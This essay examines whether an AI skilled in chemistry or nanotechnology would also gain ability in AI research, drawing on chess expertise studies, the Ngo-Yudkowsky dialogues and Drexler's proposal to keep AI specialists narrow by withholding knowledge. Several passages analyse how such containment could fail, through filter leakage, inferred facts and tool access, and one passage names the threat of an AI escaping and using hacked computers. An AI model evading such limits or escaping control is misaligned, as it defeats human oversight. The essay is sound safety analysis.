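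Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged another gap in their work. They had tested whether practice at one task improved performance at another, but not whether it helped people learn the second task faster. They allowed that it might, even if it didn't make people better at that task initially.

### What chess masters remember

Experiments with chess players give a closer view of what an expert acquires. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. He also found that a master who sees a position for five seconds can rebuild it almost perfectly. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and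 the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions.

Psychologists explain chess masters' recall of positions by chunking. A master's short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps five, like anyone else's. But over years of play the master has stored thousands of common arrangements in long-term memory, such as a castled king behind its pawns with a rook beside it. The master recognises each of these as a single chunk and needs to hold only a label for it in short-term memory. Five labels, each for a chunk of four or five pieces, are enough for a board of 20 or more. To rebuild the position, the master uses each label in turn to retrieve the pieces in that chunk. The timing of players' placements fits this account. When players copied a position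 in plain view, they rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they had taken in at one glance, so Chase and Simon treated longer pauses as the boundaries between chunks.

Chunks help with playing as well as remembering. *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) describes how a familiar pattern can bring a possible move to mind. For example, a player who sees an open file (a column with no pawns on it) may consider moving a rook there. This is how strong players can play many opponents at once, with little time to calculate. If science works the same way, a chemist who sees a benzene ring where a beginner sees six carbon atoms has learned something that helps a great deal in chemistry but doesn't help with reading a graph of training error.

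Textbooks adopted the finding that chess skill doesn't help people recall random positions, which is slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's own. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 600 times. But the advantage is small. Players rated 400 points higher recall about five more pieces from a real position and about one more from a random one.

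If anything, the correction supports the original theory. A random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will spot more of them. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulation, recall of random boards improved as the program learned more patterns from real games. When three psychologists tested top masters during a Moscow tournament in 1925, they found the masters' memory for material unrelated to chess was no better than other people's.

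### How much of this is a human limit

Research on human experts, such as chess masters, may not apply to AI. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) nevertheless treats it as a serious guide to AI and finds support in it for both sides. Sotala holds that expertise consists of field-specific mental representations, which people build through practice and feedback.

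In the revised version of his paper, Sotala retells the psychologist Gary Klein's story of a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant thought he was fighting an ordinary kitchen fire, but most of the fire was in the basement, which made it hotter and quieter than he expected. He recognized from his experience of kitchen fires that something was wrong, though he credited extrasensory perception. Nobody would expect that instinct to work in a chemistry laboratory. Sotala expects AI systems to develop representations rather like an expert's, because experts learn to get the right answer from the fewest possible cues, which is also the goal of machine learning. So chunking, or something close to it, may not be unique to humans.

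Minds may also differ in how many chunks they can acquire and use together. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, and he suspected that working memory set the limit. Sotala thinks an AI could run much larger simulations and follow several lines of thought at once.

Study time may be an even tighter limit. A common estimate is that a chess master knows some 50,000 chunks and has spent about 10,000 hours learning them, or roughly one every twelve minutes. At that rate, a master who took up chemistry would need another decade to master it. (Hans Berliner, the master in Chase and Simon's experiment, was also an AI researcher, and his backgammon program beat the world champion in 1979.) A computer program can learn much faster than a person, and one large model can hold the knowledge of many fields at once. Human specialisation is therefore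 weak evidence that an AI would have to specialise.

The research on feedback also suggests that an expert in one field might not stay limited to it. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that puts physicists, chess masters and weather forecasters among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers and parole officers among those without it. Weather forecasters repeat the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts may never find out. Much of AI research also gives quick feedback, since a computer can score a trial run as soon as it ends. An AI that knew only chemistry might therefore become expert in AI research quite quickly once it had access to the material, even if none of its chemistry helped.

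Sotala's best evidence for a skill that serves many subjects is a forecasting contest in which the best amateurs predicted political events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. The amateurs had no particular expertise in most of the questions, but they broke each one into parts and read up on whatever they needed. However, Sotala also reports that expert knowledge is of little use in long-range political forecasting. A clever outsider therefore has less to catch up on there than in chemistry.

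### Knowledge in AI programs

AI researchers had their own version of this dispute. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, who later ran the chess experiments, helped write the General Problem Solver, a program that applied the same search methods to any formally stated problem. It solved puzzles but not much else. From 1965 Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford took the opposite approach with DENDRAL, a program that worked out an unknown molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. DENDRAL generated structures that fitted the chemical formula, using chemists' rules to exclude unlikely ones. It then predicted the spectrum of each remaining candidate and compared it with the real one. Its reasoning was fairly simple, and it improved mainly because chemists gave it more rules. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power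 comes much more from its knowledge than from its method of reasoning.

A later Stanford program, MYCIN, recommended treatments for bacterial infections. Researchers removed its medical knowledge and called the remaining general reasoning program EMYCIN, usually read as "empty MYCIN". With knowledge about lungs added, it could diagnose lung disease. The reasoning program moved easily between fields, but it couldn't do anything in a new field until somebody had done the slow work of collecting the knowledge.

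Adding knowledge to a program was slow because people had to write the rules by hand. A neural network extracts knowledge from data, so the principle is much less reassuring when applied to one. A program that starts with no knowledge but can acquire it from a library is close to what Yudkowsky is worried about.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had a related debate online in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson thought a capable mind was mainly a large collection of content, meaning separate pieces of useful knowledge and skill, and that AI researchers put too much effort into clever architectures for systems that had too little content. He expected progress to come from accumulating many pieces, most of which would help little outside the fields they were made for. On his view, an AI with enough content for nanotechnology would still need separate content for AI research.

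Yudkowsky sees GPT-3's breadth as evidence against Hanson's view. In a dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favours Yudkowsky over Hanson, but he also took it as some evidence against Yudkowsky's separate claim that reasoning ability comes with the pursuit of goals in the world. Yudkowsky called GPT-3 a complicated story and described it as an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns.

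That description sounds much like a chess master's chunks, and Hanson could use it. GPT-3's training text covered both chemistry and programming, so its ability in both may show only that one network can hold both kinds of content. To test for transfer, researchers would have to train a model on one field and see whether it improved in another, as some have done. Yudkowsky even allowed that a program might prove the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, by learning shallow patterns of proof through self-play, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but a program that succeeded this way would be the kind of expert Chase and Simon described.

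GPT-3 weakens the case, based on Hanson's theory, that a chemistry AI would know only chemistry. Hanson expected content to be hard to acquire and to arrive in separate pieces, but developers found that they could train a model on text from across the internet all at once. A chemistry AI built on such a model will know a lot about machine learning, even if learning chemistry taught it nothing about the subject.

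### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that human intelligence is general. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would be the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis made the weaker claim that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

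LeCun replied two months later in a paper he co-wrote. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that real brains have limited time and memory, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. It argues that people think their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, but who is bad at chess by the standard of the best computers.

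They are surely right that a mind can learn to solve only a sliver of all possible problems. A hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways. Nearly all the possible rules for answering yes or no to those combinations have no pattern, so learning one means memorising 10³⁰ answers. But this doesn't distinguish chemistry from AI research. People do both, so both lie within the sliver, and an ability that covered only the sliver would be general enough for Yudkowsky's purposes.

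Goldfeder and colleagues make a more relevant, practical case for specialised AI. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning algorithm beats any other on average across all possible problems, so an algorithm can only do better by suiting the problems it actually faces. They also point to negative transfer, which can occur when a single network learns several tasks. The tasks share the network's limited capacity, and a correction that improves one can make another worse. They conclude that we should use one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. Unlike Feigenbaum, they don't think builders need much knowledge of the field. They accept the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods based on human expertise, but they think a system that concentrates on proteins will still do better on them than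 a general one.

This is a good argument about which systems will be best at a given task, but a weaker one about what those systems will be unable to do. The theorem's average includes patternless problems that nobody will ever meet. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share underlying structure, and chemistry and AI research have more in common than protein folding and laundry folding. They also count it as specialisation when a large model sends different questions to different parts of its network. A model specialised in this way could still do both chemistry and AI research, so this offers little reassurance to someone worried about AI research.

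Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal is an even bigger problem for anyone who wants a safe specialist. They recommend aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can learn to beat people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge it by how fast it learns new skills. Such an AI might know a great deal of chemistry and no machine learning, but by definition it could learn to do machine learning better than any human. They reject general competence as a goal, but the general learning ability they want instead is all that the more plausible version of the argument about AI research requires.

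### Experiments on nanomachines

Nanotechnology may be an especially good case for the view that knowledge is specific, because so much of what a builder needs to know hasn't been discovered yet. The LessWrong post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that even a superintelligence would need a long series of experiments in first-rate laboratories before it could make a new kind of self-replicating nanomachine. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works first time because the chips on it behave very predictably, but no one has nanomachine parts that predictable. Physicists know the relevant laws, but they have to leave out details to calculate how a large system behaves, and then check the approximation by experiment.

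The post is about how long an AI would depend on human help and doesn't discuss AI research, but it claims that most of what the AI would have to learn is extremely specific to nanomachines, so experiments on other things wouldn't teach it. It seems just as plausible that what the AI learned about nanomachines wouldn't help it with other things. For example, it might find out how strongly two tiny diamond surfaces stick together, or how often a molecular tool picks up a stray hydrogen atom. Facts like these might be nine-tenths of what it takes to build the machine, but they would be no help in training a neural network. Skill in choosing the experiments could carry over, but nobody knows how large a part of the job that is.

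Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to say that a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding. AlphaFold 2 then predicted protein structures without being anything like a superintelligence. His reply is a fair warning against declaring experiments indispensable, but it doesn't help his case for transfer. He described the method as a kind of brute statistical force applied to a database of known proteins, which makes AlphaFold a good example of a skill learned from data specific to the task.

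Another commenter thought better simulations could replace many experiments. Density functional theory, which approximates how electrons behave, already gives fairly accurate results for molecules in far less time than a full quantum calculation, and a superintelligence might find better approximations long before people would. The commenter's example of recent progress was FermiNet, a neural network. If better simulations depend on neural networks, an AI trying to avoid years of laboratory work would have to design new networks and find ways to train them. The AI nanotechnologist least likely to learn AI research is therefore one that works slowly, through real experiments, and it would be of limited use to someone who had to act within the three months to two years that Yudkowsky expects.

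## The case that a general learner can be kept narrow

Even if one general ability underlies all the sciences, an AI with that ability must still learn each science from some source, and its makers can decide which sources to give it. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular nanotechnology, built a safety proposal on this idea. He accepts that an AI may be able to learn almost anything but denies that it must therefore be good at everything. In his view, an AI that is superb at designing aircraft or nanomachines could be hopeless at AI research because nobody had taught it the subject.

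Unlike the programs Feigenbaum and Hanson had in mind, Drexler's learner could pick up a new field quickly, so its makers have to keep it ignorant on purpose.

### Learning and competence

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people overlook the option of keeping a general learner narrow because they define superintelligence by competence, following Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. But "intelligent" can also describe how well someone learns. That is what we mean when we call a child intelligent, since children can't do much yet, while we usually call an expert intelligent for doing the work well.

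People learn as they work, so we rarely need to separate intelligence as the ability to learn from intelligence as the ability to solve problems. Drexler imagines an expert who can't form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. We would still call this expert intelligent if they solved hard problems brilliantly. AI developers routinely produce systems like this by training a model and releasing a fixed version, which can answer millions of questions without changing. An AI system can also learn without acting, from records of what other systems did, and can pass on its knowledge as a file.

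The separation is less clear than it was in 2019, because a language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, even though its weights stay fixed. It does not retain what it learned after the conversation ends.

### The 2015 proposal

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) starts from a scenario in which AI can already improve AI rapidly, nobody understands how it works inside, and commercial pressure guarantees that people will use it before anyone has fully solved the problem of control. The AI in this scenario can therefore already do AI research, and Drexler asks what else people could safely build with its help.

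The first step in the proposal is to have the AI write the smallest program it can that still learns well. This follows minimum description length (MDL), a principle from statistics that favours the shortest description that does the job. Each candidate program is given lessons and then tested on what it has learned. Because the lessons come before the tests, the program need not store anything the lessons will supply. Suppose one candidate contains an English dictionary of 50,000 words, at 100 bits a word. A candidate without the dictionary is 5 million bits shorter, and if the lessons include English, it will pass the same tests, so the shorter program wins.

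Drexler expects that the same pressure will also remove hidden plans. A specific plan to act in the outside world relies on facts that take up space and don't help with learning. A hostile AI might build a plan into parts that the learner needs, but he thinks that rewriting those parts in a compact form could remove the plan without anyone having to understand it. He would rather avoid a hostile AI by returning to a version saved before any trouble and redoing development from there.

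The developers then teach the small learner, controlling everything it receives. They first give it general lessons in how to learn, then copy it and train each copy in a different speciality, such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft. The aircraft designer would study structures, heat and airflow, but not language, politics or geophysics. The developers can then shrink each specialist again, keeping only what its work requires and possibly removing even its ability to learn.

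The tasks themselves also reveal information, so an AI that handled a thousand orders for engine parts could work out a good deal about the customers. Drexler therefore proposes that a specialist start every task from the same saved state, with no memory of earlier ones. If this is too wasteful, the developers can let it keep results from earlier tasks in a standard form, such as theorems, circuits or mechanical designs.

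A narrow specialist is of little use alone, so the last step is to combine several. In Drexler's example, a customer discusses a design with a program that handles conversation and sketches. Another program turns the request into a formal physical description. Design programs propose solutions, and others test them using a separate simulation program. A curator files the good designs in a catalogue for later use, and an explainer translates the results for the customer. The programs that talk to the customer leave all the engineering to programs that work only from physical descriptions.

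Drexler says these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because people could connect harmless specialists into a system with unconstrained abilities. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the proposal, also called the range of safe applications an open question.

The proposal is less reassuring about AI research than about other subjects because the small learner, like the system that wrote it, has to be capable of improving AI. Every specialist is therefore a copy of a learner that could become an excellent AI researcher with the right lessons. The choice of lessons, the second round of shrinking and the regular loss of memory prevent this.

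### What a brilliant learner can't guess

Drexler argues that withholding knowledge can limit even a brilliant learner, because some facts could easily have been different and no amount of thinking will reveal them. His main example is vocabulary. A mind that had never encountered a human language would have no reason to guess the words of English rather than those of Chinese, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language.

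If a fact could equally well have been any of *N* things, a mind with no evidence has a 1 in *N* chance of guessing it, however clever it is. For a language with only a thousand words, each of which could take only two forms, the chance of guessing them all would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

Drexler extends the point to most of what universities teach. Much of biology depends on how life happened to evolve, and chemistry depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler adds in the 2019 report that nobody who knew physics but no language could infer a Wikipedia article.

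But a fact that the developers leave out may follow from facts they include. The colours of light that hydrogen gives off depend on the mass of the electron, so a physicist who knows the colours and the other relevant constants can calculate the mass. A system given the same information could do so too, even if its developers had withheld the mass. Drexler accepts that a developer must consider inferred knowledge as well as direct knowledge. He says the limits of what a system could infer are sometimes clear, but for samples of everyday knowledge about the world, they may be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

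### How much of machine learning could it work out?

AI research is a hard case for Drexler's method. He says that the knowledge a compact learner must keep presumably falls within the formal sciences, which in his list of academic disciplines are mathematics, computer science, logic, statistics and systems science. Machine learning draws on the same fields.

He adds that the learner may have this knowledge only implicitly. A baby's brain is very good at learning grammar, but the baby couldn't write a book about linguistics. Likewise, Drexler's program would contain an excellent learning algorithm without necessarily being able to describe or improve it. It would still probably be good at learning how such algorithms work, and some of its specialists would need explicit mathematics for their work.

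Someone who knows mathematics and statistics can derive a good deal of machine learning. Backpropagation, which works out how to correct each number in a network, applies the chain rule from calculus. The same person can also work out how large a network's random starting weights should be. Each unit multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, and the weights have mean 0 and variance *v*, the sum has variance *nv*. After ten layers the variance is (*nv*)¹⁰, leaving aside whatever else each unit does to the signal. With 1,000 inputs and *v* = 0.01, the variance grows by a factor of ten billion, and training will probably fail. Setting *v* to 1/*n* keeps the variance steady. A student could derive this rule in an afternoon, although researchers took years to make rules like it standard practice.

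Other parts of the field are facts that somebody has to measure. For example, a developer with more computing power can train a larger model or train on more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from experiments that most of the extra power should go into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind ran more careful experiments and found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. The best balance depends partly on the statistics of human writing, so no one could have worked it out from pure mathematics, and capable people got it wrong even with data. The programming language Python and the instructions of a particular chip can't be worked out that way either, because they are as arbitrary as the words of Chinese.

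Machine learning is a mixture of facts that a clever outsider could derive and facts that have to be measured. The share that could be derived is probably larger than in biology and smaller than in pure mathematics, though it is hard to put a number on it. The facts that have to be measured are unusually easy to rediscover. Measuring the mass of the electron takes a laboratory and learning Chinese takes contact with the language, but a system that can program a computer and has some data to practise on can find out for itself which networks learn well. A nanotechnology AI couldn't use its plentiful data about molecules to learn how models behave on human writing, but it could use that data to learn how to build a better model of molecules, which is already AI research.

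The developers therefore have to control what the AI can do with a computer, as well as withhold textbooks. Drexler's design offers a way to do this, since his specialists work with assigned resources and exchange information in fixed formats. A specialist can't use a simulation program to train a neural network if the program accepts only a molecule and returns only its energy, but it can run machine-learning experiments if the program executes any code it sends. The restriction becomes harder to maintain the more the work depends on new methods of simulation.

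AI research may be one of the hardest subjects to keep from an AI. Politics and the details of human institutions look much easier to withhold, because an isolated system cannot run its own experiments on them. The difficulty of withholding AI research is less of a problem for Drexler than it sounds, because his main aim was to prevent a system from acting as a powerful agent in the world. An AI that had worked out machine learning but had never heard of the internet would lack much of what it needed to do what Yudkowsky fears, which is to escape and use that skill on hacked computers.

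### Yudkowsky's exception for biology

In a March 2023 article for *TIME* magazine, which the forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes at length, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs. He said that if he had complete freedom to write the laws, he might allow one exception, for narrowly trained AIs. Developers could train these AIs only on problems in biology and biotechnology, not on text from the internet, and would have to stop before the AIs started talking or planning. He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the ban at all.

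The exception is a concession that what an AI learns affects how dangerous it is, at least for a while. If an AI that became skilled in biology immediately became skilled in everything else, leaving internet text out of its training would make no difference, and there would be no reason to treat biology separately. MIRI's later note on medicine takes a similar position.

Yudkowsky's condition about talking and planning limits how capable such an AI may become, whatever its subject, so he didn't concede that a developer can keep raising its ability and rely on its ignorance. Drexler's specialists, by contrast, are superintelligent within their fields. Yudkowsky thinks inventing nanotechnology requires planning, among other steps, so an AI that could do it would presumably break his condition. The exception fits a successor to AlphaFold much better than it fits an AI meant to perform a pivotal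 act.

One sentence about an imaginary law is weak evidence of his view, especially as he was ready to give it up, but it does narrow the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Drexler both think a restricted education helps, and they differ over whether it still helps once the learner is very powerful.

### Keeping the material away

Yudkowsky's side could reply to Drexler that an AI able to invent nanotechnology would have to found a new field with few experiments and few examples to copy. Learning machine learning, a young field that already exists, would be easier, so the AI should be able to do it from very little material, perhaps a single textbook. Bensinger's definition likewise allows an AI to have the machinery for a field it has never studied.

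The basic ideas of machine learning also take up little space, and a program that trains a small language model can fit in a few hundred lines. *Introducing talkie* gives some early evidence of how well a learner can use a few examples from an unfamiliar field. It describes tests of language models trained only on text from before 1931, which contains nothing about digital computers. After seeing a few Python programs, the models could write some correct new ones. They did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. Writing short programs is much simpler than AI research, and these models couldn't found a field of any kind, so the result supports the reply only modestly.

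Drexler answers that developers control access to the material, and that they should supply none if a little would be enough. He argues that, at any level of intelligence, a system can't perform a task that requires information it doesn't have, and one part of a larger system can't pass on information it lacks. This is surely correct as a statement about information, but in machine learning a system might produce the missing information itself.

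Withholding all machine learning material would also be difficult in practice, because many chemistry papers use neural networks. Suppose that a developer starts with a million papers, of which 50,000 discuss machine learning. A filter that removes 99.9 per cent of those still leaves fifty. Fifty scattered papers might be useless to a slow learner, but the reply is about an exceptionally fast one. A more powerful learner needs a better filter, and the developer may not know how good the filter has to be until it has failed.

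Besides the filter, Drexler wants specialists that can no longer learn, or that forget everything after each task, so that they can't gradually learn a new profession from a few hints. However, inventing nanotechnology may require accumulating knowledge in this way. An expert without long-term memory could solve a single problem, but founding a field takes a long series of results, each building on earlier ones. The expert would have to leave notes for later tasks, and in Drexler's system the catalogue of designs serves as those notes.

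The case for narrowness therefore depends heavily on what the catalogue needs to hold. If a record of successful parts is enough, the system can make progress for years without storing anything about AI. But if nanotechnology needs entirely new concepts, as Yudkowsky expects, the specialists would have to pass these on too, and a catalogue that can hold any useful new idea can also hold ideas about how to learn faster. Engineers rely heavily on standard parts, which supports Drexler's view, but they do so in fields that somebody has already founded.

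By 2019, Drexler treated tight limits on knowledge as only one option. He pointed out that a good translation program needs broad knowledge, including of sport, culture and technical subjects, but its only job is to turn one text into another. He expected training to keep such systems to their tasks, just as engineering a racing car for speed keeps it from carrying a busload of passengers. He also expected developers to share knowledge freely between specialized systems, because a program that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from knowing mathematics.

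This may be a good way to get well-behaved products, but it does less to rule out ability in AI research. A program that could translate any machine-learning textbook perfectly would have to understand a lot about machine learning. Nobody would have trained it to do research, but like Yudkowsky's red-car driver, it might need only a small push to do it. Drexler expected competition to strip out abilities a system didn't need, and said an efficient translation program would never plan a vehicle's path. Developers have since found it worthwhile to sell single models that translate, write code and do much else.

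Drexler could fairly say in 2015 that his proposal fitted normal research practice, since researchers commonly trained a new network on a known dataset for one purpose. Developers now usually build a capable system from a general model already trained on text about machine learning. To follow Drexler, they would have to train a new model without that material or extract a compact learner from the general one. Drexler suggests that extracting skills from a trained system may be easier than learning them from experience. Either option is extra work that a developer in a hurry could skip, and Yudkowsky's claim is about what developers will get if they skip it.

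## The case that transfer is a matter of degree

Drexler would limit what an AI knows by choosing what to teach it. In his 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo suggested that training also determines how strong each of an AI's general abilities is. He mostly discussed the ability to pursue goals in the world and seldom mentioned AI research, but his reasons apply to both. If he is right, an AI that can do nanotechnology would probably have some ability in AI research, and the question is whether it would have enough to be dangerous.

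### Abilities that come in amounts

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's first conversation, Yudkowsky said that science is more dangerous than pure mathematics partly because a scientist has to model the real world at all. Ngo replied that modelling the world is "a very continuous variable", with physics equations that are hardly different from mathematics problems at one end and people running around in physical bodies at the other. He thought developers could plausibly train an AI scientist on data closer to a file of particle collider results than to what a person sees and hears. He said that acting on the world is also a matter of degree, and that good science takes far less of it than running a company does.

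His clearest example was planning over time. An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might become very good at interpreting the results, yet forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because long-term memory is a separate skill that its training never required. Such an AI could perhaps compare two small neural networks in an afternoon, but it couldn't carry out a year's research on a new architecture.

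Yudkowsky answered that limits like this can stretch. As he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten, and Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a factor of a hundred. An AI trained on two-day experiments could work for 20 days if its limit stretched tenfold, and for more than six months if it stretched a hundredfold. A developer who relied on a short attention span would need to leave a very large margin.

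Ngo also suggested predicting which abilities training will add by comparing the extra reward an AI nanoengineer gets from starting to model people with the extra reward it gets from becoming a better nanoengineer. The same comparison works for skill at machine learning, which would add the most reward for a nanoengineer that lacked good simulations. Yudkowsky objected that humans built nuclear power stations though evolution had never rewarded them for it. Ngo thought this happened only because of the genomic bottleneck.

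Ngo gave the theory behind this view in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He thinks there is a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence, because a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them abstractly. For example, a network could store every product of two two-digit numbers as 8,100 separate facts, but for six-digit numbers it would need 810 billion, and learning how to multiply takes much less room. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so his theory gets less credit for fitting them. Yudkowsky replied that someone could accept the theory and still doubt that models like GPT-3 would keep getting deeper until they generalised as well as people do.

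### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky usually regards the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein as very narrow. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an argument of Ngo's that turns this against him:

1. Before anyone builds an AI with general intelligence, narrower AIs will be better at scientific research than village idiots.
2. Village idiots still have the core of general intelligence that, according to Yudkowsky, chimpanzees lack.
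3. Village idiots and Einsteins have very similar brains, so it would be surprising if the research ability of narrow AI ran out in the small gap between them.

If a system without the core can overtake somebody who has it, it is hard to see why lacking the core should stop the system just short of Einstein. Ngo was willing to replace the village idiot with someone at the tenth percentile of human intelligence.

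Yudkowsky rejected the first claim. He suspected that AI without much general intelligence would reach its limit below the level of a village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction. Ngo thought GPT-3 might already talk more sensibly about advanced science than a person at the tenth percentile. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 was better read but shallower, and that such a person could overtake it in a narrow area with enough pay and training. He added that rearranging scientific sentences isn't science. If a future GPT could hold its own against an economics professor using only arguments it had read somewhere, he wouldn't count that as scientific ability. Ngo said this made it harder to find a test on which they would disagree.

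The argument depends heavily on what counts as research. If explaining known results is enough, a narrow AI could outperform the person at the tenth percentile quite easily, but that wouldn't enable a pivotal act. If research means discovering something new, that person contributes almost nothing, as Ngo agreed, so an AI could outperform them with one minor discovery and still be far below Einstein. Ngo's third claim requires the person's scientific output to be similar to Einstein's, and it isn't, even though their brains may be similar.

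Ngo then asked how much more slowly science would progress if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if such a civilisation never built general AI. Ngo thought it would be a strange coincidence for humanity to be so close to the minimum intelligence required. Yudkowsky replied that it was no coincidence, because if less intelligence were enough, less intelligent people would have developed the internet and be having the same conversation on it.

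The argument that humans only just cleared the bar works for whichever threshold came first, but Ngo thought that was civilisation rather than science. He pointed out that tinkering can produce better spears and ploughs, but not relativity. Once people had farms and cities, they reached modern physics within a few thousand years, with brains that had probably changed little. That history doesn't guarantee that they only just cleared the bar for physics. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the gap in ability between barely managing agriculture and barely managing computers must be narrow, though he thought human brains might have changed more in recent millennia than he used to believe.

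Mathematics has since provided a partial test. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while it was still far from general. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended, but he saw designing nanomachinery as a different order of problem. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Yudkowsky then called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The two remarks are compatible, because a canary gives warning before a disaster. The article also raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like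 mathematics and coding. Even that limit would offer little reassurance about AI research, which consists largely of mathematics and code.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky replied more broadly to Ngo that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth functions, and that people imagine a single smooth curve only when they don't know the details. Human history had a threshold at communication or culture, and he thought the lesson was to expect some other strange thresholds in the history of AI. His view that science needs every piece in place implies such a threshold, since an AI with nine of the ten pieces might make almost no progress.

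Ngo thought that people would make this more gradual by doing whatever the AIs couldn't. He argued that culture made such a sharp difference to humans because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky said that his own model included something similar, which was why he expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it could bypass people entirely.

Human help can make up for a skill an AI lacks, which makes it less safe to rely on the AI being incapable. An AI with every skill AI research needs, except a sense of which small experiments will scale up, might do the research poorly alone but superbly with an expert's help. If it escaped, it would lose that help, so the missing skill would still offer some protection unless the AI found another expert.

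Carl Shulman, another participant, described how smooth progress can produce something like a threshold. In a comment on Ngo's write-up, he said that lowering the error rate at each step of a long chain of reasoning could have far more than proportionate effects in programming and engineering. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete about 0.6 per cent of its projects. At 99 per cent per step it will complete 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it will complete 90 per cent. Ngo could point to the gradual rise in the reliability of each step, and Yudkowsky to the jump in finished projects from almost none to most. A small amount of transfer from chemistry to AI research could therefore matter a great deal at levels of reliability where the completion rate rises steeply, and hardly at all at other levels.

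Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how far to trust a general theory of intelligence. Ngo said that powerful abstractions get messier when people use them in the real world, usually in ways that make them apply less. He gave the example of Yudkowsky's early writing on self-improving AI, which left out how much progress would come before any AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky admitted missing that AI would advance rapidly by more boring means, such as using far more computing power. But he denied that his abstraction had failed, and insisted that a very simple pattern can generalise across weak similarities. He said that the human brain is large but the idea that explains why it works is much smaller. That may be true, but an idea can apply to two fields and still explain only a small part of one of them.

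### Chalmers on correlated capacities

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a more exact way to talk about degrees in *The Singularity* (2010), which reconstructs Good's intelligence explosion without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. The explosion needs a self-amplifying capacity, *G*, such that a system with more *G* than its maker can build a system with proportionately more again. If each generation has 10 per cent more than the last, *G* grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers suggests that *G* might be programming ability.

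People mostly care about capacities other than *G*, such as doing science or making peace. Chalmers calls such a capacity *H*. It need not amplify itself, so it will explode only to the extent that it is correlated with *G*. He says *G* strictly tracks *H* if *H* always grows at least in proportion to *G*, so that doubling *G* at least doubles *H*. *G* loosely tracks *H* if *H* will reach any given level once *G* is large enough, even if *H* rises by only one point each time *G* grows tenfold. Loose tracking is enough for *H* to explode along with *G*.

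Without such a link, there is what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Programming ability might increase greatly while the ability to solve scientific problems stayed the same. He considers it an open question how closely these capacities are correlated, and warns that correlations found in humans may not hold in AI systems. But he thinks the obstacle can probably be overcome, for two reasons. First, the correlation only has to hold within some type of system, because designers can keep building that type. Second, *G* doesn't have to lead to *H* directly, as long as it leads to the ability to create systems with *H*. For example, a brilliant designer of minds might be able to create happy minds without being happy.

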